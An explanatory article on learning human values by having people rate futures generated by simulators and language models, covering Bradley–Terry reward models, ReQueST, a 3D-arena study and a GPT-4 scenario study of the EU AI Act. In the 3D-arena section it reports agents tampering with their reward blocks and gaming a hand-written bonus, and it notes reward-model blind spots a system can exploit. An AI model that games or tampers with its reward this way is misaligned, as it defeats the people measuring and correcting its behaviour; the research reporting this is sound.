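# Generating hypothetical futures with language models and world simulators for people to rate

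## Why people are asked to rate generated futures, and the steps involved

Asking people to rate generated futures is a way to learn what they value in situations nobody has lived through yet. A generative model, such as a language model or a simulator, produces an account of a possible future, and people read, watch or play through it and then judge it. Some researchers study the judgements themselves. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), for instance, asked 234 people to assess machine-written stories about the effects of a European transparency rule. Others use the judgements to train a value model, which predicts how good people would find an outcome. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues did this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), on small tasks such as a driving game and with simulated users instead of people.

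The generator is the model that produces a future, and the rater is the person who judges it. A scenario is a written future, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a simulator outputs.

Asking people to rate generated futures is an indirect way to learn about their values. It is used because ordinary feedback can teach a value model some things but not others.

### How a value model learns from feedback

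The usual raw material is a comparison: a rater sees two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. The value model is a function $V$, nowadays mostly a neural network, that gives each output a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

$$P(\text{rater picks } A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(V(A) - V(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

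Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Engineers call the trained network a reward model when they use it to train another system, and they call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards replies that score well.

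The formula uses only the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that anyone can therefore add the same constant to the scores of all replies to a given prompt without changing any prediction. They add a small term to the training objective that pulls the scores towards zero. This makes scores from different models comparable, but it supplies no new information about the raters. The scores still can't measure the effect of anything that is the same on both sides of every comparison.

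### The memory clinic

Take a town in the year 2080 where a clinic deletes painful memories for any resident who asks. Two value models are on offer for judging it. The first counts only how happy the residents report themselves to be, $h$, on a scale from 0 to 10. The second also counts how well they know their own past, $k$, from 0 to 1, and gives it a weight of five: $V_2 = h + 5k$. (All the numbers here are invented for illustration.)

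Today there is no such clinic, and nearly every choice a town faces leaves $k$ unchanged. Suppose raters compare a town with short commutes ($h = 7$) to the same town with long ones ($h = 6$), with $k = 1$ in both. The first model scores them 7 and 6, and the second scores them 12 and 11. The gap is one point in both models, so both predict that 73% of raters will pick the short commutes, and no number of comparisons like this one would distinguish the two models.

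If raters compare the town with the clinic ($h = 9$, $k = 0.4$) to the town without it ($h = 7$, $k = 1$), the first model scores the two towns 9 and 7 and predicts that 88% of raters will choose the one with the clinic. The second model scores them 11 and 12 and predicts 27%.

People who lose memories today usually lose other things too. Someone with dementia loses a great deal besides knowledge of the past, so the judgement that dementia is bad fits both models. Telling the models apart requires a rater to judge a case in which happiness goes up while self-knowledge goes down, and in ordinary life this rarely happens without other important changes.

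The people who hold the two views may not notice the difference either. Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) observes that even though grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, the person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip. It then gives a hypothetical example of two people with slightly different concepts of happiness. Both find it obvious that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and they could agree on 99.9% of such questions without ever discovering that they mean different things. Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to make the same point, since a consequentialist and a deontologist agree about every railway junction where one track is empty.

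### How far familiar feedback can reach

The clinic numbers were chosen to illustrate a point, but the point holds in general. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what different kinds of feedback leave undetermined about a reward function, even with infinite data. They prove that noisy comparisons between whole trajectories leave two things open. First, reward can be moved earlier or later along a trajectory in ways that don't change which course of action is best, so this ambiguity is harmless. Second, the reward can take any value for a step that cannot be reached from the starting point in the environment where the feedback was given, which for now includes deleting a chosen memory at a clinic.

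This does not matter while the environment stays fixed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes from the same result that if raters see everything and err in the way the formula assumes, their comparisons completely determine the best policy. It becomes a problem when someone uses the value model in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues note that there is no guarantee when the reachable states are very different, and that the learned values there will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend a pattern one way rather than another.

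Inferring values from what people do, instead of asking them to compare outcomes, is even riskier. Behaviour reveals at most what an action is worth on average over its possible results. Suppose a present-day therapy leaves memories intact in 95% of cases and wipes some of them in 5%, and people's choices show that its average worth is 10. Both results could be worth 10, or the first could be worth 11 and the second −9, since $0.95 \times 11 - 0.05 \times 9 = 10$. Records of who chose the therapy can't show which is right, yet a treatment that always wipes some memories would be worth 10 in the first case and −9 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the odds change between the old environment and the new one, then for any answer one might want in the new environment, some set of values gives that answer and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. This is an existence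 proof, so a real learning algorithm may not reach a perverse answer, but the data won't prevent it from doing so.

Experiments suggest that real value models can agree on familiar cases and still disagree on new ones. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a language model five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the familiar distribution. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarisation task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model selected the best of 16 new replies, two models from different pretraining runs selected different replies more than half the time. Some of those disagreements could be near-ties, so a second finding probably matters more. Models from other pretraining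 runs scored the replies a given model selected markedly lower than that model did, and the gap persisted in larger models.

Where human feedback leaves a reward model's values undetermined, they seem to come partly from what the network learned before it was trained on any ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". In the paper's own controlled training runs, the gap between the two families narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took about 100,000 preference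 pairs, and even that many weren't enough with a third base model, Qwen. One-word answers are a limited test of values, but they show fairly clearly that reward models can inherit leanings nobody chose.

*GIFT* (2026) gives a simpler example from robotics, in which a reward function learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values when the robot is given molding clay, even if the clay does the same job. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from the literature that such ensembles still have blind spots that a system can exploit during training.

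The obvious remedy is to ask people for feedback on the unfamiliar cases themselves. One could instead ask them for a general rule, such as how much knowing your own past matters compared with being happy, but Reddy and colleagues doubt that people can foresee every case a rule would have to cover. It is easier to judge one case than to write a rule for all of them. The cases don't exist yet, so a person or a program has to invent them.

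### The six steps

Studies differ a good deal in their details, but most of them fit one procedure. Here it is for the clinic.

1. **Specify the future.** What goes in is an open question about values, ideally one on which candidate value models disagree. What comes out is a brief: a town in 2080, a clinic that deletes memories safely and on request, everything else much as today. Some systems search for the disagreement automatically.
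2. **Generate it.** The generator takes the brief and returns one or more candidate futures. It also has to invent everything that the brief left out, such as who uses the clinic, and what their families make of it.
3. **Screen it.** The candidates go in, and those fit to be shown come out. A draft in which a resident grieves for a brother whom she has just forgotten should fail here. Barnett and colleagues had two of the authors check whether each story depicted the harm that they had asked for.
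4. **Present it.** A screened future becomes something that a rater can take in, with a question attached: a page of text, a clip, a world to walk around in. The researcher also settles what the rater learns beforehand and which version comes first.
5. **Collect ratings.** The rater's time and attention go in. Out come labels, which may be numbers, categories ("good", "unsafe", "neutral") or choices between two futures.
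6. **Fit a value model.** The futures and their labels go in, and out comes a function that scores futures no one has rated. It can show where the next question should fall, and then the procedure returns to the first step.

Some studies stop before the later steps. Barnett and colleagues averaged the ratings without fitting a value model, because they wanted to know which harms people thought the rule would reduce. Reddy and colleagues went through all the steps repeatedly.

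### Kinds of generator and kinds of rating

The generator in the second step may be a world model, a learned simulator trained on records of an environment to predict what comes next, given the current state and an action. It produces trajectories. Because no records exist from towns with memory clinics, this kind of generator is much better suited to driving than to a scenario set in 2080. A language model doesn't need such records and can write the clinic scenario immediately, drawing on what people have written about memory, grief and medicine, including fiction. Interactive world simulators are world models whose output a person can watch or act in. A rater could walk through the town and look at the faces in the waiting room, but would find it hard to see what the residents have forgotten.

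A rating can express how good a future is, how plausible it is, or which of two futures is better. Plausibility is weaker than probability. Barnett and colleagues defined it for their raters as "being reasonable to conclude something may happen", and asked about it on a separate scale from severity. The separation matters because preference data look the same whether raters are judging how good a future is or how plausible it is. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences between trajectories, the standard input for learning what people want, to correct a world model's predictions of what would happen. A rater who clicks on the town without the clinic might think it the better place to live, or just find it more believable. Unless the question makes clear which is meant, a value model will treat futures that raters found implausible as futures they disliked.

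Comparing two futures shows which one a rater prefers, but not whether the rater finds either acceptable. A rater who finds both towns dreadful still has to pick one. With a fixed scale, the rater can score both badly, though the scores are only informative if different raters use the scale in roughly the same way.

Whatever form the rating takes, people are rating the future as the generator depicted it. In a driving game, researchers can check the depiction by running the same manoeuvre in the real game. In hindsight simulation, where a rater sees a simulated outcome of a decision before giving feedback on the advice that led to it, the real outcome may become known later. For the town in 2080, there is usually nothing to check against. Suppose the generator writes two drafts from the same brief. In one, a woman deletes the memory of her brother's death and sleeps properly for the first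 time in years. In the other, she keeps coming across photographs of a boy she can't place. Raters give the first draft an 8 and the second a 3. The clinic and the raters' values were the same in both cases, so the five-point difference came from details the generator made up, and no one can tell which draft is closer to what would happen.

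## Synthesising trajectories in a learned simulator

Researchers have carried out the six steps most fully in games and small control tasks, where enough recordings exist to fit a simulator. Reddy and colleagues call their version ReQueST, for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It is meant for an agent (a program that acts in an environment) that has to learn a task nobody has described in a formula. Some states of the environment are dangerous, and only the user knows which. The user can recognise a good or dangerous state on sight, but answering each question takes time. ReQueST is therefore designed to use few questions and to show the user simulated crashes instead of causing real ones.

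### How ReQueST works

The work starts with the simulator. An agent takes random actions in a training environment, with no user involved, and the researchers fit a generative model to the recordings. For a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$ of states and actions, the model gives a probability:

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and each later factor is the probability of the next state given the current state and action. When the states are pictures, one network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, the simulator predicts the next list, and another network turns the lists back into pictures a user can view.

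Next, an optimiser searches the simulator for a trajectory worth asking about. The user goes through it one transition at a time (a state, an action and the state that follows) and labels each transition good, unsafe or neutral. The researchers then fit an ensemble of four neural networks to all the labels collected so far. The networks differ only in their random seeds, and each gives a probability to each label. The reward model averages the four and multiplies by a fixed reward $R_c$ for each label $c$:

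$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c$$

In the driving game, $R_c$ is 10 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for unsafe. A transition that the ensemble rates 50% likely to be good, 30% neutral and 20% unsafe therefore gets a reward of 4.8.

The search then restarts with the improved reward model, and the user decides when to stop. By that point, the trajectories with the highest and lowest predicted rewards should look right to the user, and the ones the networks disagree about should be hard for a person to judge too.

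Finally, the agent acts in the real environment using model predictive control. It tries out sequences of actions in the simulator, adds up the predicted rewards for each, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from its new state. The labelling never puts the agent in danger, but the random exploration at the start might. Reddy and colleagues respond that one simulator can serve many later tasks, and that recordings of careful experts could replace the random exploration.

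### Choosing the question

The best question is the one whose answer would improve the agent most. Nobody can compute this in a realistic environment, because it means averaging over every possible trajectory and working out the best policy after each possible answer. ReQueST uses rough substitutes instead, called acquisition functions and written $J(\tau)$. The optimiser looks for

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \big[\, J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau) \,\big]$$

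The second term penalises trajectories that are improbable under the simulator, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In each round, the optimiser normally runs once for each of four choices of $J$.

| $J$ is large when | What this is meant to expose | Typical query in the driving game |
|---|---|---|
| the four networks disagree | cases where a label would change the reward model | the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
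| predicted reward is high | behaviour that scores well and shouldn't | the car drives along the road and takes a turn |
| predicted reward is low | unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary recordings | the car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| the trajectory is far from all labelled ones | regions without labels, whatever their predicted reward | the car stands still, since most recordings show it moving |

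Disagreement is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between each network's probabilities and the ensemble's average. Suppose two networks give a transition a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the other two give the reverse. The disagreement is about 0.37. If all four networks give 50% to each, the disagreement is zero, even though each network is as uncertain as it can be. The search therefore finds cases that the labels have not settled, and skips those where the networks agree that both outcomes are equally likely. An optimiser does this search, whereas for the memory clinic a person had to think of a town on which two value models would disagree.

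Searching for novel trajectories helps find errors that the ensemble's uncertainty doesn't reveal, particularly early on, when there are too few labels for that uncertainty to be reliable.

Queries with a high predicted reward work as a safety check. In a small navigation test, the first labels came from demonstrations that led up and to the right towards a goal. The reward model extrapolated from these labels and also assigned high rewards to positions beyond the goal in the same direction. The search for high rewards quickly produced positions in the far corner, and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it. The same search is dangerous when an agent acts on the results without a rater checking them first.

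No acquisition function was best in every task. When the researchers removed them one at a time, losing the low-reward queries hurt performance most in the driving game, while only losing the disagreement queries mattered in the navigation task. On images of digits, novelty helped at first but hurt later, because the optimiser kept producing similar-looking images.

### Tests with simulated users

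Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three problems, using simulated users who took their labels from the correct answers. The results therefore show how well the method chooses questions under ideal conditions, but not whether people could answer those questions.

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. A query is one synthetic image, and the label is the digit. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. In the navigation task, a point moves across a square towards a goal region and has to avoid a trap. It starts near the goal in the lower left during training, but in the test it starts in the upper right, with a nearby trap in the way. Car Racing is a top-down video game in which the agent should cover new stretches of road without driving off the road. Its training and test conditions were the same.

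For comparison, the researchers trained reward models on labels for trajectories that an agent produced in the training environment, either by following the current reward model or by acting at random. ReQueST outperformed these baselines on all three problems. In navigation, its reward model detected every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap. The baseline reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

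The navigation result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers put the trap where the training agent would hardly ever go, and they themselves call the baselines' failure unsurprising. When they ran MNIST and navigation with identical training and test conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Synthetic trajectories seem to be more useful than real ones when the agent will meet situations that its training environment lacks, and real ones are at least as good otherwise.

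Comparing optimised queries with random samples from the same generative model separates the effect of the search from that of the simulator. The random samples also produced useful reward models on MNIST and in navigation, but more slowly. In Car Racing they did much worse than optimised queries, probably because random driving rarely produces the unsafe cases that mattered there.

### Realistic or informative

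The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the optimiser penalises unlikely trajectories, even informative ones. As an invented example, an ordinary drive might have $J = 0.1$ and $\log p = -5$, and an impossible leap across the map might have $J = 0.6$ and $\log p = -15$. With $\lambda = 0$ only $J$ counts, so the optimiser picks the leap. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the drive scores −0.4 and the leap −0.9, so it picks the drive. The choice switches at $\lambda = 0.05$. In the strictest setting, which the paper writes as $\lambda = \infty$, the optimiser chooses actions and the simulator computes the later states.

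The best setting varied by task. On MNIST it was an intermediate value, which allowed somewhat unrealistic digits. It was zero in navigation and strict realism in Car Racing.

The navigation result was close to guaranteed. The researchers tried only the two extremes of $\lambda$, and they describe the task as a sanity check in which $\lambda = 0$ should do better and strict realism should fail. Each query was a single step from the starting corner, and the agent can move at most a hundredth of the square's side in one step. A query that obeyed this limit could never get near the trap on the far side, but with $\lambda = 0$ the point could jump anywhere.

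Car Racing had the opposite problem. Even with a heavy penalty on improbable trajectories, the optimiser produced clips that made no sense to a viewer, so the researchers had to start every query from a real frame. With no penalty, the search for novelty sent the car to the white void at the edge of the map. Reddy and colleagues conclude that unrealistic queries are worth using only when the agent will face very different conditions, since they are harder to interpret. Human raters may well need more realism than these tests suggest, because a person who watches a car teleport has to guess what they are being asked, while a program that reads coordinates can easily label a teleporting point.

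According to a footnote in the paper, the generative model in the MNIST experiment was trained on all ten digits, partly so that it could produce the ones from 0 to 4. Those digits were therefore unfamiliar only to the reward model. The experiment shows that a search can find cases a reward model lacks among those the generator has already seen, but not that a generator can produce cases missing from its own data. The other two tests don't show this either, because the researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand in the navigation test, and nothing changed between training and test in Car Racing. A town with a memory clinic would be new to both the generator and the value model.

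### Human raters in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced the simulated users with human contractors, who made the recordings and rated the results. It also moved the method to a 3D arena seen in the first person. Two apples lie in the open, and a third sits behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by walking up to it. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge.

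Contractors first explored the arena while trying not to fall, and the researchers trained a simulator on recordings of this. The simulator predicts the coming frames pixel by pixel from the frames so far and a sequence of actions. In training, the researchers compared its predictions with real frames up to 150 steps ahead, so that long clips would stay coherent enough for a person to rate.

Instead of using the three labels, the contractors drew reward sketches. Each contractor moved through a 50-frame clip and drew a curve with the mouse, and the curve's height at each frame was the reward for that frame. The instructions were to keep the curve at zero when no apple was visible and raise it as the agent got closer to the nearest visible apple, reaching the maximum when the agent stood right in front of it. As soon as the agent came too close to the edge, the curve had to drop straight to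 the minimum.

The researchers collected sketches in two rounds. In the first, they used 500 clips that the simulator produced from random actions, and fitted a reward model to the sketches. In the second, an optimiser searched for 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low predicted reward, and the researchers used sketches of these to correct the model's mistakes. The optimiser could change only the actions, so these clips were strictly realistic in ReQueST's sense. Altogether the contractors spent about 160 hours exploring and 10 hours sketching.

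A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true rewards, learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. With ReQueST there were 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all the falls before deployment were due to mistakes contractors made while exploring. However, the ReQueST agent ate only two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent moving at random.

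The researchers also removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure with new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe. This partly provides the test that MNIST didn't, because the simulator's training data contained no examples of the bad outcome. The data did include positions close to the edge, however, and people could rate those low. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such border region. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, for example, is safe until its grip opens.

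Sketches were much more useful than labels here. With only the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten and so counted as "good", while a sketch gives some information about every frame with an apple in it.

#### The dangerous blocks

In another version of the arena, the walls stay up and there are two red blocks on the floor. The environment signals rewards through the distance between the blocks, so an agent that bumps into one changes its own reward. This is a small model of tampering, where a system interferes with the mechanism that scores it. The standard agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and it hardly ate any apples.

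ReQueST produced the only agent that could do the task. Its rewards came from contractors who watched clips and were told to give the lowest mark near a red block, so moving the blocks gained it nothing. It still touched the blocks more often than agents fell off the edge in the other version, mainly in the smaller arenas, where the blocks are close to the path to the apples. The result depends on raters recognising tampering, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find forms of it that people can't recognise.

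#### When the simulator fails

Apples in the simulated clips sometimes appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long clips could degrade into a jumble of colours. If the blocks were out of view in the first frame, the simulator put them in arbitrary places. Training on more recordings helped, but the improvement levelled off at around 100,000 trajectories. The simulator trained on that many still had these faults, so the researchers suspect its architecture is the cause.

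These faults affected the ratings. If a clip was too blurry to follow, contractors had to draw a zero, the same rating they gave a clip with no apple in view. The reward model therefore learned to value the two equally. This is a milder form of the confusion between implausible and bad futures, and an option to skip the clip would have prevented it.

The researchers also had trouble telling good reward models from bad ones. A model's error on held-out sketches didn't reliably predict how well the agent would do, partly because the agent visited states that the clips hadn't covered. So they chose the training settings by running agents in the actual arena. They note that this isn't possible in a real-world task, where the aim is to know that an agent is safe before it acts.

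One failure came from the reward rather than the simulator. Because the sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, a perfect agent would have walked up to one and stayed there. The researchers added a hand-written bonus for a sudden drop in predicted reward just after a high value, which normally means that the agent has eaten the apple. Some agents collected the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, and looking back.

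### What later work changed

Both studies are old by the standards of machine learning. Later studies keep the learned simulator but change much of the rest of the method, starting with how the trajectories are generated.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) reran ReQueST in Car Racing with labels from a real person. ReQueST's optimiser took more than three minutes to produce each 50-step clip. In their own method, DROPJ, a person drives in the simulator with the arrow keys for five minutes in total, occasionally leaving the road on purpose, and a program cuts clips at random from the recordings. These clips were more varied than the optimiser's. With the same kind of labels, they also led to better driving, though the evidence for this is weak ($p = 0.06$ over ten trials per method).

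When people invent the cases, they are limited by what they can foresee, which is the problem ReQueST was built to avoid. A map of the clips shows a few regions that only the optimiser reached. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations that the agent needn't prioritise. That is reasonable for a driving game, but anyone who wants to learn values for unfamiliar situations is looking for such cases. The researchers also suggest starting with human play and then adding a round or two of optimisation, which seems better suited to that purpose.

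They also changed the question. The rater says whether each of two clips is safe, and chooses the better one only if both are. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a target probability of 1 for the safe clip if only one is safe, and 0.75 for the preferred clip if both are. A target of 0.75 corresponds to a score gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, but no finite gap gives a probability of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips further apart. The resulting agent slowed down in turns and almost never touched the grass, but it covered less road than an agent trained on plain preferences.

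A second person rated the same 600 pairs. Both raters skipped 172 pairs, because of hallucinations in the simulator or because the case was unclear. Where both gave an answer, they disagreed on 6 of 293 pairs that involved an unsafe clip (2%) and on 22 of 97 pairs that didn't (23%). The raters agreed much more about whether a car was on the grass than about which of two acceptable drives was better, and most questions about a future society are presumably closer to the second kind. Two raters are too few to say much more. The method does need accurate safety judgements, since it broke down when the researchers deliberately corrupted more than 15% of the answers on unsafe pairs.

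Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from settings such as intensive care, where nobody can let an agent experiment. They ask which simulated trajectories to show if the aim is a good policy from as few comparisons as possible. Their method draws queries from policies that could still turn out to be optimal, so it doesn't spend the rater's time on behaviour that no sensible agent would choose. This contrasts with ReQueST, which deliberately asks about terrible behaviour as well. Once the comparisons are in, the agent chooses the policy that maximises the average of

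$$\hat R(\tau) - u_R(\tau) - u_T(\tau)$$

where $\hat R$ is the estimated reward of a trajectory, $u_R$ measures how far the reward models that still fit the ratings differ about it, and $u_T$ does the same for the simulators that still fit the recordings. The agent thus keeps away from places where either model is guessing.

Pace and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, in the simpler case where raters compare recorded trajectories. The bound is the sum of two terms. One shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded transitions, and the other with the square root of the number of comparisons. More ratings reduce only the second term, so they can't make up for a simulator that is wrong because it was trained on too few recorded transitions.

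In robotics, *Ctrl-World* (2025) ran a robot's control policy inside a video world model and had people mark each imagined attempt at a physical task as a success or a failure. It then fine-tuned the policy on the successes. If an attempt succeeds only because the world model got the physics wrong, it will still be marked as a success unless the person notices the error.

*PRIMT* (2025) uses foundation models, which are large pretrained networks, both to propose trajectories and to judge them. When one trajectory is clearly preferred, a language model rewrites it, changing as few steps as possible, so that it is no longer preferred. The reward model can then attribute the difference to the steps that changed. The memory clinic example needed this kind of comparison, which changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. People could rate such pairs too, but here the judgements come from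 models, so they are evidence about human values only to the extent that the models judge as people would.

Raters can also help to repair the simulator itself, as in *RENEW*, provided that they judge realism and not success. In a maze, an agent that passes through a wall may reach the goal sooner, and a preference for it would reward the simulator's mistake. To learn from judgements of realism, the method puts the simulator in the place of the reward model:

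$$P(\text{rater finds } A \text{ more realistic than } B) = \sigma\big(\log p(A) - \log p(B)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the simulator assigns to the states in each trajectory, given the actions. The method chooses queries where an ensemble of simulators disagrees, much as ReQueST does with reward models. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised the share of correctly predicted moves in ten-by-ten mazes from 88% to 97%. Building a simulator from scratch this way is very inefficient, since it took about a million comparisons to match training on a thousand recorded transitions. A program that knew the true rules made all of these comparisons, so we don't yet know how well people would do.

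## Writing future scenarios with language models

Learned simulators are trained on recordings, and there are no recordings of life under a law that isn't in force yet, so a study of such a law has to use a language model instead. In early 2024, Barnett and colleagues used GPT-4 to explore how Article 50 of the EU's AI Act might affect the harms of AI-generated news. Article 50 requires AI providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. It also requires publishers to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. GPT-4 wrote short stories about harms in 2029, then rewrote each as if Article 50 applied, and people rated both versions.

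### From 50 harms to 117 pairs of stories

The list of harms came from stories people wrote for an earlier study, *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023). The study surveyed 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers in EU countries. Each wrote about 300 words on how generative AI could damage the news environment within five years. The harms in these stories fell into ten themes, such as labour, security and well-being, and 50 specific types.

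Barnett and colleagues gave GPT-4 almost the same assignment as the human writers: a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, with a setting, characters and a plot. The human writers, however, had chosen the harm themselves. In a pilot, the researchers gave GPT-4 some of that choice by specifying only a theme, and they collected ten stories on each theme.

GPT-4's stories often repeated the same few types of harm. Nine of the ten well-being stories involved mental harm, two involved addiction, two involved reputational damage, and none involved physical harm. All ten autonomy stories involved machine autonomy, but in none did a character lose their orientation in the news. Nine of the ten social cohesion stories involved polarisation, and none involved discrimination. Most of the education stories were about students learning about fake news. Trustworthiness was the only theme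 whose ten stories covered every type of harm on the list.

This comparison is slightly biased against GPT-4 because the list of harms came from human stories. The human writers therefore cover the whole list, and harms that appear only in GPT-4's output don't count. Still, a researcher who had relied on the broad prompts would have mistaken ratings of mental harm for ratings of well-being.

For the main study, the researchers therefore used a separate prompt for each of the 50 types, changing only the name of the type ("polarization in regard to social cohesion", for example). They generated three pairs of stories per type, 150 in total. For each pair, they first prompted GPT-4 to write a story set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the full text of Article 50 and prompted it to rewrite the story with this law in force. In both prompts, they instructed GPT-4 not to analyse the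 events, let characters reflect on them, or offer any way of resolving the harm.

Two of the researchers then independently checked every pair. A pair passed if one found that it depicted the intended harm and the other found that it did so at least somewhat. If only two of a type's three pairs passed, GPT-4 wrote a replacement for the third. If fewer passed, the researchers dropped the type. This removed 11 types and left 39, with 117 pairs.

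When the prompt asked for physical harm, GPT-4 wrote about anxiety and paranoia. When it asked for abstract harms such as a lack of accountability or explainability, GPT-4 usually went back to writing about misinformation. It never produced a usable story about discrimination, and the researchers suspect that its safety training prevented it. Machine autonomy had appeared in every autonomy story in the pilot, but it failed the check once the prompt asked for it by name.

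Dropping these types was reasonable, since a story about the wrong harm would have made the ratings harder to interpret. But it meant the generator's limits affected the results. Three of the four types under legal rights failed, so the study's findings on legal rights cover only copyright. If labels on AI-generated content greatly reduced discrimination, this study could not have shown it.

### What the raters answered

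The 234 raters lived in the United States, where the stories take place. Each read three pairs, and each pair went to six raters. Three of the six read the original first, and the other three read the rewrite first. A test found no order effects.

After each version, the rater scored the scenario from 1 to 5 on how severe it was, how plausible it was, how many people the harm could affect, and how specific the risk was to vulnerable groups. Barnett and colleagues supplied short dictionary-based definitions but no example of what deserves a 5, because they wanted people to use their own intuitions, so one rater's 4 may be another's 3. The change in score between versions is more reliable than the scores themselves, because the same person scored both and a habit of scoring high cancels out.

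The rewrites scored lower on average than the original stories. Severity fell by 0.38 from 3.66, the number of people affected by 0.23 from 3.79, specificity to vulnerable groups by 0.13 from 3.06, and plausibility by only 0.03 from 3.94. Severity went down in 40% of individual scenarios.

| Theme | Pairs | Severity of the original | Change after the rewrite | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
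| Legal rights (copyright only) | 3 | 3.78 | −0.89 | p < 0.05 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 3.78 | −0.72 | p < 0.05 |
| Labour | 15 | 3.83 | −0.63 | p < 0.001 |
| Political | 12 | 4.08 | −0.56 | p < 0.001 |
| Well-being | 6 | 3.94 | −0.44 | p < 0.05 |
| Trustworthiness | 15 | 3.44 | −0.36 | p < 0.05 |
| Media quality | 36 | 3.59 | −0.34 | p < 0.01 |
| Security | 6 | 3.67 | −0.11 | not significant |
| Social cohesion | 12 | 3.33 | −0.06 | not significant |
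| Education | 6 | 3.42 | −0.05 | not significant |

Ten themes and four scales give 40 comparisons like these. Twelve reached p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two, so the rewrites clearly changed how people saw the stories. The ranking of the themes is much less certain, since legal rights comes first based on only three pairs.

Results for single types of harm are even less reliable. With three pairs and six raters per pair, each type should have 18 ratings, but the published averages are in multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, which suggests that each came from only eight to ten ratings. One interesting finding is that the law might make media fatigue worse, because a label gives tired readers one more thing to process. The rise was 0.22 points. If nine people rated those stories, their ratings rose by a total of two points, which one or two raters could account for.

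### What the fall in severity measures

GPT-4 wrote the law's effects into each story, and the raters only judged the result, so the table doesn't show which harms the law would actually reduce.

In one original story, a reader named Mary is stuck in a partisan echo chamber. In the rewrite, an "AI-generated" label prompts her to question what she reads and look for articles by human authors with opposing views. She ends up in charge of her own opinions. Raters scored the rewrite two points lower for severity. The lower score makes sense for a story in which the label works, but the raters had no say in whether it would.

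A simple model shows how the two things combine. Suppose severity falls by $d$ points when a story shows the label working and stays the same when it doesn't, and that the label works in a share $q$ of GPT-4's rewrites. Then

$$\text{average fall in severity} = q \cdot d$$

The raters' values determine $d$, the fall in rating when the label works, and GPT-4's assumptions about cause and effect determine $q$, the share of rewrites in which it works. An average fall of 0.38 could mean that $d$ is 2, as in Mary's case, and the label worked in 19% of the rewrites. It could also mean that the label worked in all of them but raters cared about it much less, with $d = 0.38$. A policymaker wants to know how often labels would work in reality. If they worked 5% of the time and $d$ were 2, the expected fall would be 0.1.

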